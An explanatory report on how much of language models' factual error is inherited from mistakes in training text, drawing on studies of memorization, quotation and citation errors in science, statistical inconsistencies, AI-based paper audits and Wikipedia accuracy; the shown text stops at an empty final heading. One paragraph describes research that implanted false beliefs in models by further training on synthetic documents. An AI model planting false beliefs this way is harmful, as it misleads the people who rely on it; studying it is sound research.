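# How much of a language model's factual error comes from errors in its training text

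## What counts as an inherited error and what has to be measured

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and all of them sometimes state things that are false. Some of these false statements repeat human mistakes in the scientific papers, news, encyclopaedias and web pages that the models learn from. Others arise in the model, which can make errors even when its sources are correct or when it has no source for a claim. Nobody has a single reliable figure for how much of the error comes from each, partly because the question has several versions with different answers.

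Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next word in the training text more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as density estimation, in which the model approximates the probability distribution its training text came from. Training minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a passage $x$ of that text. The formula does not depend on whether $x$ is true, so a false sentence that many people write gets a high probability, just as a true one would. *Truthful AI* (2021) accordingly describes the method as training a model to imitate what humans would write in a given context. A second stage, post-training, is meant to make the model a useful assistant, and according to Kalai and colleagues it removes some common misconceptions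 and conspiracy theories.

The training text, or corpus, comes largely from the web. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, learned from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages, along with other sources. Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*), so no one can check every sentence. Most commercial developers do not disclose exactly what they used, so outsiders often cannot search the text at all.

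A factual test consists of questions and an answer key, which lists the answers the test treats as correct. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built one from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They collected eight responses to each question and had a second language model compare each response with the key. The grade for a question is the share of its responses that are correct, excluding any that are partly correct or unverifiable. Most popular tests are cruder and give one point for an answer that matches the key and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

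A test records an error when a model's answer doesn't match the answer key, but the key itself may be wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the questions in *TruthfulQA*. The researcher disagreed with the key on 7, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were careless mistakes by the researcher.

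A model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", a word with two meanings. The broad sense, which is the useful one here, covers any plausible falsehood, whatever its cause. The narrower sense covers only output with no grounding in the training text or the user's prompt, so it excludes a mistake copied faithfully from a web page.

### Presence and cause

A model's false statement is an inherited error if it repeats a falsehood in the training text and the model would not have made it had that text been correct. The inherited share is the fraction of a model's real factual errors that are inherited. Searching the corpus can show whether it contains the falsehood, but not what the model would have said if the text had been correct.

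A sentence can appear in both the training text and a model's output without that copy being the cause, and this is common, at least when models reproduce exact wording. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) whose second half the model could supply word for word from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained again, and the new models still completed about 40% of them. Some were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. Others remained in the corpus as near-duplicates or shorter fragments. When Liu and colleagues filtered out approximate matches too, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy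 experiment with 1,000 sequences on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that it could also still complete a significant fraction of them. Measuring what a model would have done without a false claim therefore requires correcting every wording of that claim in the training text.

Researchers on memorization have a formula for this kind of question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ as

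$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on it, and $M$ measures how accurately that model predicts $x$. The first average runs over models that saw the document and the second over models that did not. For a false claim $f$ the corresponding quantity is

$$I(f) = P(\text{model states } f \mid \text{actual text}) - P(\text{model states } f \mid \text{corrected text})$$

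The two formulas differ in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues leave out one document at a time. Leaving out one copy of a widespread text barely changes the model, so a misconception repeated on thousands of pages would get a low score even if the model had learned it entirely from those pages. Second, they delete the text, while the definition of an inherited error calls for correcting it. After a deletion, the model may still answer wrongly because it has no information on the subject, whereas after a correction it has at least been trained on the right answer. Deletion experiments will therefore tend to understate inheritance.

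These comparisons also take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents, which was feasible only because the models were small, at about 112 million parameters. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models trained on complementary halves of the data gives an unbiased estimate, though the estimate is noisy. Researchers can also run the comparison in the other direction by adding a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models further on synthetic documents asserting false facts, and found that this often, but not always, implanted the belief.

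### Four groups of recorded errors

Without retraining, the practical course is to sort the errors that a test has recorded. The order of the checks matters.

The first step is to check the answer key, because if the key is wrong and the model is right, there is no error to explain. If the key is right, the next step is to search the training text for the model's false answer. If the false answer appears there, the error may be inherited, whether or not the true answer appears too. If only the true answer appears, the model misrecalled it. If neither appears, the model fabricated its answer. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations in much the same way, but has no category for faulty keys.

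Misrecall accounts for a large share of current models' factual errors. Calderon and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before the fact in question, and the strongest ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, could supply 95–98% of the facts either by completing the passage or by answering a question placed at its end. The same models did much worse on plain questions without the passage. More than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 failed on were ones it could produce in their original context, so its main problem was accessing what it had stored. The test is poorly suited to detecting inherited errors, however, because it covers fairly prominent facts and takes its answer key from Wikipedia, so a model that repeated an uncorrected Wikipedia mistake would score as correct. Fabrication would persist even with a perfect corpus, since Kalai and colleagues prove that models trained on error-free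 text still err.

An invented example shows how the sorting yields a figure. Suppose a test records 100 errors.

| What the check finds | Recorded errors (invented) | Could correct text have prevented them? |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong and the model right | 20 | There was no error |
| The text contained the falsehood | 15 | Possibly |
| The text contained only the truth | 50 | No |
| The text contained neither | 15 | No |

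Only 80 of these are real errors, so the inherited share is at most 15/80, or about 19%. Dividing by all 100 would give 15%, but that would count the test's errors as the model's. The share could be lower than 19% because the model might have made some of the 15 errors even if the training text had been correct. If it would have made 5 of them anyway, the share is 10/80, or 12.5%.

The true share of inherited errors can be higher than this ceiling for two reasons. First, the search can miss a falsehood that the corpus expresses in other words or only implies. Second, a test doesn't record an error that its own answer key shares. Suppose 5 more answers were marked correct because the key repeated the same popular falsehood as the training text. Counting them would make the share 20 out of 85, or 24%. Errors hidden this way are likely to be inherited, because the falsehoods most likely to get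 into a key are ones that many people believe, and those are likely to appear often in the training text.

### Hard cases

Some of a model's wrong answers were correct when the training text was written. Ravichander and colleagues found that some of the nonexistent software packages that models recommended did appear in the training text, because the packages had since been deprecated, meaning that their maintainers no longer support them. These stale answers count as inherited errors if the text is judged by today's facts, which raises the inherited share, but not if it is judged by what was true when it was written. The second standard fits the idea of human error better, because the author made no mistake. Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by including only facts that do not change with time.

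Similarly, a model that states fiction as fact has not inherited an error from its training text. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. The stories are not wrong about the laws, but GPT-3 repeated them outside the fictional setting in which they made sense. Ravichander and colleagues put facts taken out of context in the same class as false ones, so that class is broader than inherited error.

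Jokes that look like research are harder to classify. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. At least one of the preprints said it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the preprints as factual, so it is reasonable to treat them as factual claims and to say that a model that learned in training that bixonimania was real would have inherited an error. It is doubtful that any model did, because little time had passed and a chatbot with live web search could have found the pages when asked.

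A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text that it would have guessed anyway. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compared how probable a continuation is after its original opening with how probable it is after openings drawn at random from the training text. Their example is "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized were common in this way. They didn't measure whether the sequences were true, but a wrong name or date can be a natural guess for the same reason. The error in the text may also account for only some of the model's wrong answers. If a model gives a certain false answer in 50 of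 100 attempts, and would give it in 30 had the text been correct, then $I(f)$ is 0.2 and 20 of the 50 errors are inherited.

Finally, the corpus may contain both the true and the false version of a claim. Ravichander and colleagues mention Barack Obama's birthplace, which accurate news articles give as Hawaii and conspiracy websites as Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" may have learned it from those websites, even if the correct answer was also in its training text. But the error could also be a failure to recall the correct answer, since models often fail to recall facts they have stored. This is therefore a possible inherited error, and only a comparison with a model trained on corrected text would show whether the websites caused it.

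### Why 5% false text does not mean 5% inherited errors

We can infer a model's rate of inherited error from the share of false statements in its training corpus only if the model matches its training distribution perfectly and produces statements at random, without a question to answer. If 5% of the statements in the corpus were false, 5% of such a model's statements would be false too.

Answering questions is different, because the number of inherited errors depends on how the false statements are spread over the facts. Suppose a corpus states every fact 20 times, 19 times correctly and once wrongly. Then 5% of its statements are false, but a model that always gives the most common version of each fact makes no inherited errors. If the corpus instead states 5% of the facts wrongly all 20 times and the rest always correctly, 5% of its statements are still false, but the same model gets 5%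 of the facts wrong.

How often an error appears in the training text does not fully determine whether a model repeats it, either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a false continuation can become more probable than the correct one when the truth is rare or appears in inconsistent forms. Snoswell and colleagues traced an extreme case, the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which apparently arose when a scanning process merged two columns of a 1950s paper. Google Scholar listed only 22 papers containing the phrase in April 2025, yet GPT-3 consistently completed excerpts from the original papers with it. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. This shows that a model can learn a rare error, although the excerpts were a much stronger cue than an ordinary question would be.

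The choice of questions can affect a model's measured error rate more than the error rate of its training text does. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions to elicit misconceptions, and 437 of these were what remained of a set after they discarded questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly. The best model they tested answered 42% of the 817 falsely. That figure depends on how the questions were selected as much as on the model, so it isn't an estimate of the web's error rate.

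The inherited share of a model's errors also depends on how many other errors it makes. If two models trained on the same corpus each make 30 inherited errors in 1,000 answers, the share is 10% for a weaker model that makes 270 other errors and 50% for a stronger one that makes only 30. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. Within most model families, the larger models were less truthful on the misconception questions; the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. On control questions, which changed one to three words to ask for ordinary trivia, larger models were more truthful. The larger models were making fewer other errors but at least as many inherited ones. Most of those models had no post-training, so the trend may not hold for current chatbots.

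## Counting errors in the scientific literature

Scientific papers are easier to check than most human writing because they name their sources, so anyone can compare a claim with the work it cites. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1980s, mostly in medicine. They count a mistake in the bibliographic details, such as a misspelt author or a wrong page number, as a citation error. They count a claim that misstates the cited work, or that the work does not support, as a quotation error, even if the claim is a paraphrase.

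### Quotation errors in medicine

A study of quotation errors usually starts with a random sample of references from a few journals in one specialty. Specialists then find each cited work and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Jergas and Baethge (2015) reviewed 28 such studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. Of these, 25 used some form of random sampling and 15 had at least two raters working independently.

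The raters usually grade each error as major or minor. In a major error, the source contradicts the claim, is unrelated to it or fails to support it. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives the example of authors who wrote that their human subjects' blood levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. They cited a study of lead poisoning in rats, whose kidney trouble had persisted after their blood lead fell to normal. A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact. For instance, one paper referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

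*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations from 22 medical fields. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%) and that 8.0% contained a major error (6.4–10.0%). The quotations dated from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not measurably improve over that time. It was only slightly lower in journals with a higher impact factor.

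The 8.0% is a better guide to wrong content than the 16.9%. The larger figure includes some secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, and the claim itself may be accurate. Raters also agree less about minor errors. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It averaged 0.73, which is good, in the seven studies that reported it, but it was only 0.26 in the one study in the 2015 review that calculated it separately for minor errors.

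Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculated 95% prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain a further study's result 95% of the time, of 5% to 46% for all errors and 2% to 26% for major ones. Some of this variation probably comes from the choice of journals. Mogull recalculated the rates from two studies of orthopaedic journals and got 34.2% for the one with a sample from 2007–8 and 17.9% for the one with a sample from 2009. But the two studies had similar rates for the two journals they both sampled (22.8% and 20.0% for one journal, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other).

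### References or quotations as the denominator

In 2015 Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4%. Their estimate a decade later was about a third lower because they had changed the denominator, not because medical authors had become more careful.

A bibliography lists each work once, but the text may cite it several times. If an article cites a work in three places and misrepresents it in one, it has one error per reference but only one error in three quotations. Many early studies divided the number of errors in the text by the number of references, which inflates the rate. Mogull found 804 errors for 3,337 references in 15 studies, or 24.1 per 100 references. Only four of the studies reported how many quotations they examined, and these averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. Mogull applied that ratio to the rest and estimated 5,535 quotations in all, which gives an error rate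 of 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction to the 28 studies from their earlier review, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly their new figure.

| Review | Studies | Denominator | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
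| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Mogull's total is the lowest partly because it leaves out secondary quotations wherever the original data allowed.

The correction may go too far. Some studies recorded at most one error per reference. If an article cites a work twice and gets it wrong both times, such a study counts one error, and dividing by two quotations gives 50% when the true rate is 100%. Consistent with this, the 22 studies in the 2025 data for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. They think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

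### Other fields and bibliographic mistakes

There is less evidence outside medicine, but the rates are similar. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* compared 250 random citations with the works cited and found errors in 25%. The citations came from Science, Nature and three other prestigious journals, according to Times Higher Education.

For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) emailed researchers a paragraph that cited one of their articles. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences were not statistically significant. On a separate question, 6.5% answered that their article was unrelated to the claim and 1.6% that it contradicted it. The total, 8.1%, is almost the same as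 the rate of major errors in medicine. The match may be partly luck, since only about 2% of the invited researchers replied, and four in five of those worked in the health or life sciences. Few of these errors are likely to be corrected, since 46.4% of respondents had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing about it, while 11.3% had taken some action.

Citation errors are probably more common than quotation errors. The online evidence summary *Citation accuracy* reports that a 2008 review by Wager and Middleton found citation error rates from 4% to 67% across biomedical studies, with a median of 38%. The rates for computer science in *GhostCite* (2026) look far lower. Of 56,381 papers from 2020–2025, only 0.24% had a confirmed error in the details of a reference, and another 0.86% or so had a reference that nobody could trace. But *GhostCite* checked by hand only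 the 2,530 references that an earlier step had flagged, so it would have missed many small errors. Language models may also have invented some of the untraceable references, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate from before such models as its baseline for ordinary mistakes.

### Copied references

Authors often copy a reference from another paper instead of taking it from the original, and repeated misprints reveal the copying. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) studied citations to twelve well-known papers, mostly in physics. One, published in 1973, had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of these had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

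Coincidence cannot explain how often the same misprint recurs. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint of a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That estimate is too low, because changing one digit of a four-digit number can produce only 36 different mistakes, and some typing errors are more likely than others. But even if all 196 misprints were single-digit errors, spread evenly over the 36 variants, each would appear only about five times.

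The counts yield an estimate of how many citing authors consulted the original. If $T$ is the total number of misprints and $D$ the number of distinct ones, then $T - D$ authors repeated a misprint that someone else had introduced. Giving the other $D$ authors the benefit of the doubt, the share $R$ who went to the original is about $D/T$, or 45/196 = 0.23. A fuller model assumes that each new author takes the reference from the original with probability $R$, otherwise copies it from an earlier paper, and in either case may introduce a new misprint. With $N$ citations in total, it gives

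$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D}$$

which comes to 0.22. For the twelve papers this formula gave values from 0.11 to 0.58, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

That is an estimate of copied references rather than unread papers. An author may read the original and still copy the reference from elsewhere, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously rule this out. References to famous papers may also be copied more often than references to obscure ones, but only famous papers have enough misprints to analyse.

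Copying makes one author's slip recur in the same form, but repetition alone does not make it the most common version. The most frequent misprint appeared 78 times, while 4,105 citations of the same paper had no misprint, so a language model that gave the most common version would still get the page number right.

Authors also copy content. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports that Cole and Cole quoted a passage from Ortega with several distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, six repeated every distortion.

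### Claims that spread through chains of citation

Thousands of documents state that irrigated agriculture produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that make one of these claims or are cited for it, and traced the citations back. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as sources contained original data. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, ended in a document that gave neither data nor a source, or did not contain the number. For example, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it.

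The claims also changed as authors repeated them. Some turned "up to 40%" or "40–45%" into "40%", and others confused the water that irrigation withdraws, part of which flows back, with the water it consumes. In 9% of citation paths a hedged claim became a definite one, and in about 8% the reverse happened.

Puy and colleagues calculated from the available data that irrigation could account for between 18% and 50% of grain production and between 45% and 90% of water withdrawals. They did not show that the two figures are wrong, but the literature states them too precisely and misreports what many of the cited sources contain. A language model trained on these documents would be unlikely to learn about the uncertainty, because authors rarely dispute the figures.

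Wakeling and colleagues describe an analysis by Stang and co-workers of how later papers cited a published commentary on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. In 98% of the indirect quotations, authors presented the commentary as supporting the scale's use in systematic reviews, when it actually opposed that use. A model that followed the majority of these papers would repeat the error.

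The rate of major quotation errors allows a rough calculation of how claims decay. Suppose each author takes a claim from the previous paper in a chain, with an 8% chance of a major error at every step. The chance that the claim has gone wrong somewhere within $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^n$$

This is 15% after two steps, 22% after three, 34% after five and 57% after ten. Even the five-step figure is very uncertain. It would be 10% at the low end of the prediction interval (2%) and 78% at the high end (26%).

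The formula assumes the steps are independent, so a claim quoted correctly four times is as likely as any other to be misquoted the fifth time. Some claims are probably much easier to misquote than others. If authors misquoted a tenth of all claims 80% of the time and never misquoted the rest, the average would still be 8% per step, but only 10% of claims would be wrong after five steps, compared with 34% under independence. The formula also assumes that nobody goes back to the original and corrects the claim. And many claims don't pass through a chain of quotations. If a hundred authors each quote the original directly, about eight will misrepresent it and the rest will give a model the correct version.

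### Inconsistent statistics

Redoing a paper's arithmetic can reveal errors in the paper itself, which checking quotations from it would miss. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the p-value, so software can recalculate it.

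Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to extract and check 258,105 results from 16,695 articles. In 9.7% of the results, the reported p-value did not match the other reported numbers, even allowing for rounding. In 1.4%, the mismatch was gross, meaning that it moved the result across the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. As with quotations, the error rate depends on the denominator. A typical article reported about eleven results, so the rates were higher when counted by article, with 49.6% having at least one mismatch and 12.9% having a gross one.

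Statcheck raises some false alarms. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier hand check of 49 articles, which had found inconsistencies in 4.3% of results. Statcheck's rate was 7.2%. Much of the difference arose because statcheck treats "p = .000" as an error, and most of the rest because it can't recognise p-values that were properly adjusted for multiple tests. For gross mismatches the two methods nearly agreed, at 1.0% and 0.9%. Statcheck also read only about two-thirds of the results covered by the hand check, because it skips most tables and any result in a non-standard format. A more critical assessment of the program is *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024).

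The gross mismatches affected 1.56% of the results reported as significant but only 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Recalculating the p-values lowered the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%. Nuijten and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had rounded in their own favour, had failed to double-check welcome results, or had found such results easier to publish. Whatever the cause, errors that go mostly in one direction distort what a reader or a model learns from many papers more than errors that cancel out.

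The pattern extends beyond psychology. *Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Experimental Linguistics* used statcheck on articles from 2000 to 2023 and found at least one mismatch in half of those with significance tests. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found a rate of 38.7% in a much smaller sample of 173 articles. Such errors seem to be preventable. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar ones that did not, and found that inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it.

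### Audits by language models

Language models can look for a much wider range of mistakes, including faulty proofs, wrong formulas and text that contradicts a table. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. One instance of the model looked for mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half concerned mathematics. Most were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect the results or mislead a reader.

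To measure the false alarms, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, so 16.8% were false. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Together these rates imply about

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

real mistakes per paper. This is only a rough estimate. The 316 flags all came from papers in which the checker had reported something potentially serious, the people checking them were the study's own authors, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

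One of the confirmed mistakes is in a 2018 paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so Bianchi and colleagues infer that GPT-5 learned the right number in training. If the 2018 paper was also in GPT-5's training text, which is likely but unconfirmed, the model learned the right number despite being trained on the wrong one too.

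False-alarm rates vary so much between audits that an unchecked count of errors means very little. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". One model answered yes for almost every article, and another for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The researchers checked some of these claims and found that a few were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others were wrong. The automated checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) did worse on real papers. A second language model rated 14% of its top findings true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false findings came from failures to match references to a database, which is a reason to distrust automatic counts of missing references too.

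Better systems exist. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve systems on 30 recent preprints containing 357 planted errors, and most had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. With the same prompt, the share of errors caught varied by about 50 percentage points across three leading models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found a similar gap, with the best system catching 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

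Real errors are a fairer test of an error-finding tool than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 papers in mathematics and computer science containing 29 errors in proofs or equations that had led to a correction or retraction. A single request to a language model found more than half of the errors, and the full tool found nearly all of them. These errors were serious enough for someone to have noticed them already, so the result may not carry over to undiscovered ones.

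### Misquoted sources and false conclusions

These rates don't measure the share of scientific statements that are false. Mogull's examples of major quotation errors include a paper that cited an article by Lowe for the claim that drinking alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer. Lowe's article is about treatment and doesn't mention causes. But alcohol does increase the risk, so a model that learned the claim from the citing paper would have learned something true. It would make an error only if asked what Lowe had found.

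Baethge and Jergas point out that even a correct quotation does not help if the cited work is invalid. A falsehood quoted this way passes every check for quotation errors, enters the training text, and may stay there after the journal has retracted the original paper.

A paper can contain errors and still reach a true conclusion. One mistake that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed was a faulty step in the proof of a theorem about neural networks, but a theorem with a bad proof can still be true. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who mistypes a test statistic of 12.03 as 1.203. Statcheck would report a gross inconsistency, although the p-value and the finding would both be correct. It would not flag a badly designed experiment if the reported numbers were consistent.

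## Counting errors in news, encyclopaedias and web pages

Most writing outside science doesn't name a source for each claim, so researchers need another standard for counting its errors. They have asked subject experts, Wikipedia editors and the people quoted in news stories, and they have compared articles with one another. These judges have different ideas of what an error is. Some studies report the share of articles with at least one error, while others report the share of individual claims that are wrong, which is usually much smaller.

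### Errors per Wikipedia article

In the best-known comparison, from 2005, the journal Nature sent experts pairs of entries on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without saying which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. The reviewers found only four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Many of the others were small, such as calling the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

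Britannica objected that the journal had used excerpts of some articles and had not checked its reviewers' assertions, but Nature (2006) stood by the comparison. For estimating inherited errors, the main problem is that the totals include omissions. An omission in the training text gives a model no false statement to repeat, although it may lead the model to fabricate one.

In July 2025 a German newspaper, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, published a check of more than 1,000 random articles from the German Wikipedia. According to Smallbones and Kolbe (2025), in *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*, an AI system first flagged possible errors and the newspaper's archivists then examined them. More than a third of the articles were counted as faulty, which required two people to agree that something in the article was wrong.

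*Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, from heise online, reports that at least 20% of the articles contained outdated information and almost as many contained information that had never been correct. It is doubtful whether outdated text counts as human error. One article put the number of Indonesian speakers at 160 million, which may have been right when it was written, but the number has since passed 200 million. Later coverage tends to combine the two problems. Nieberg (2026), in *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*, gives a single figure of 40% for errors and outdated information together, about twice the share of articles with statements that were false from the start.

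The newspaper also made mistakes. Its list of errors included the German article's description of the route of the A99, a road in Scotland, but the newspaper later admitted that Wikipedia had been right.

A smaller check of the English Wikipedia found a much higher error rate. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked ChatGPT every day for a month to find at least one error in that day's featured article. Featured articles have passed a review by Wikipedia's volunteers and make up 0.1% of the encyclopaedia. Bayer, an editor since 2003, checked each alleged error and agreed with at least one in 28 of the 31 articles. ChatGPT also raised false alarms, such as claiming that a cited news story did not support a sales figure for the video game Terraria when the story did contain the figure.

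The errors Bayer confirmed had various causes. In 2020 an apparent vandal changed the number of floors listed for a New York skyscraper, and the wrong number stayed in the article's summary box for five years while the opening paragraph gave the right one. Another article stated that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, although, according to the article's source, it only lacked roads for vehicles. Medical authors make the same kind of quotation error.

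In a third article, a template that converts units displayed 5 miles as 10 kilometres instead of 8. The wrong number appeared only on the finished page, not in the text that editors write, so a model could learn it only if its developers had collected the finished page.

### Article rates and claim rates

Taken at face value, these results suggest that the English Wikipedia's best articles are more than twice as likely to contain an error as random articles on the German one. Part of the gap probably comes from the methods, since Bayer told ChatGPT to find an error and was the only judge of its answers. But featured articles also tend to be long, and a long article has more chances to go wrong. If a proportion $p$ of all claims is false and the errors are independent, the chance that an article with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

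$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 2% of claims false and 50 claims per article, this comes to 64%. The table gives the result for other lengths and error rates.

| Claims per article | If 0.5% of claims are false | If 2% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% of articles have an error | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% |

If 63% of articles contain an error, the share of claims that are false could be 2% or only 0.5%, depending on how long the articles are. Bayer corrected 35 errors, or 1.1 per article, which is about 0.6% of claims if a featured article makes 200. The true rate could be much higher, because ChatGPT only had to find one error in each article and usually stopped after one or two.

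### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Sampling individual claims avoids the problem of article length. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from the November 2024 English Wikipedia. They built a system that searches the rest of the encyclopaedia for passages that conflict with a given fact. It flagged 44 of the 700, and human checkers confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Semnani and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because their system may have missed some contradictions.

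This figure is a lower bound on contradictions, however, not on false statements. When two facts contradict each other, both count as inconsistent, even if one is true. If every contradiction paired a true statement with a false one, only about 1.6% of facts would be both false and contradicted. The share could be lower still, since a single wrong date that conflicts with ten correct mentions makes eleven facts inconsistent.

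However, the method can't detect a falsehood that no other article contradicts, because the others either don't cover the subject or contain the same mistake. Mistakes that many articles share are also the ones a model is most likely to learn. Where Wikipedia does contradict itself, the training text usually includes the true version too, so a model's wrong answer might be a failure of recall.

To study the types of contradiction, Semnani and colleagues collected a separate set of 331 contradictions from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and in 23% the two numbers differed by only one, often in a date. In one of the larger discrepancies, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gave a birth date that made him 34. If a model gave one figure and a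 factual test's answer key had the other, the test would count the model's answer as an error, even if the mistake was in the key.

Contradictions seem more common in some subjects than others. Semnani and colleagues report rates of 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, but these figures include unconfirmed contradictions, so they are not comparable with the overall rate of 3.3%.

### History and health pages

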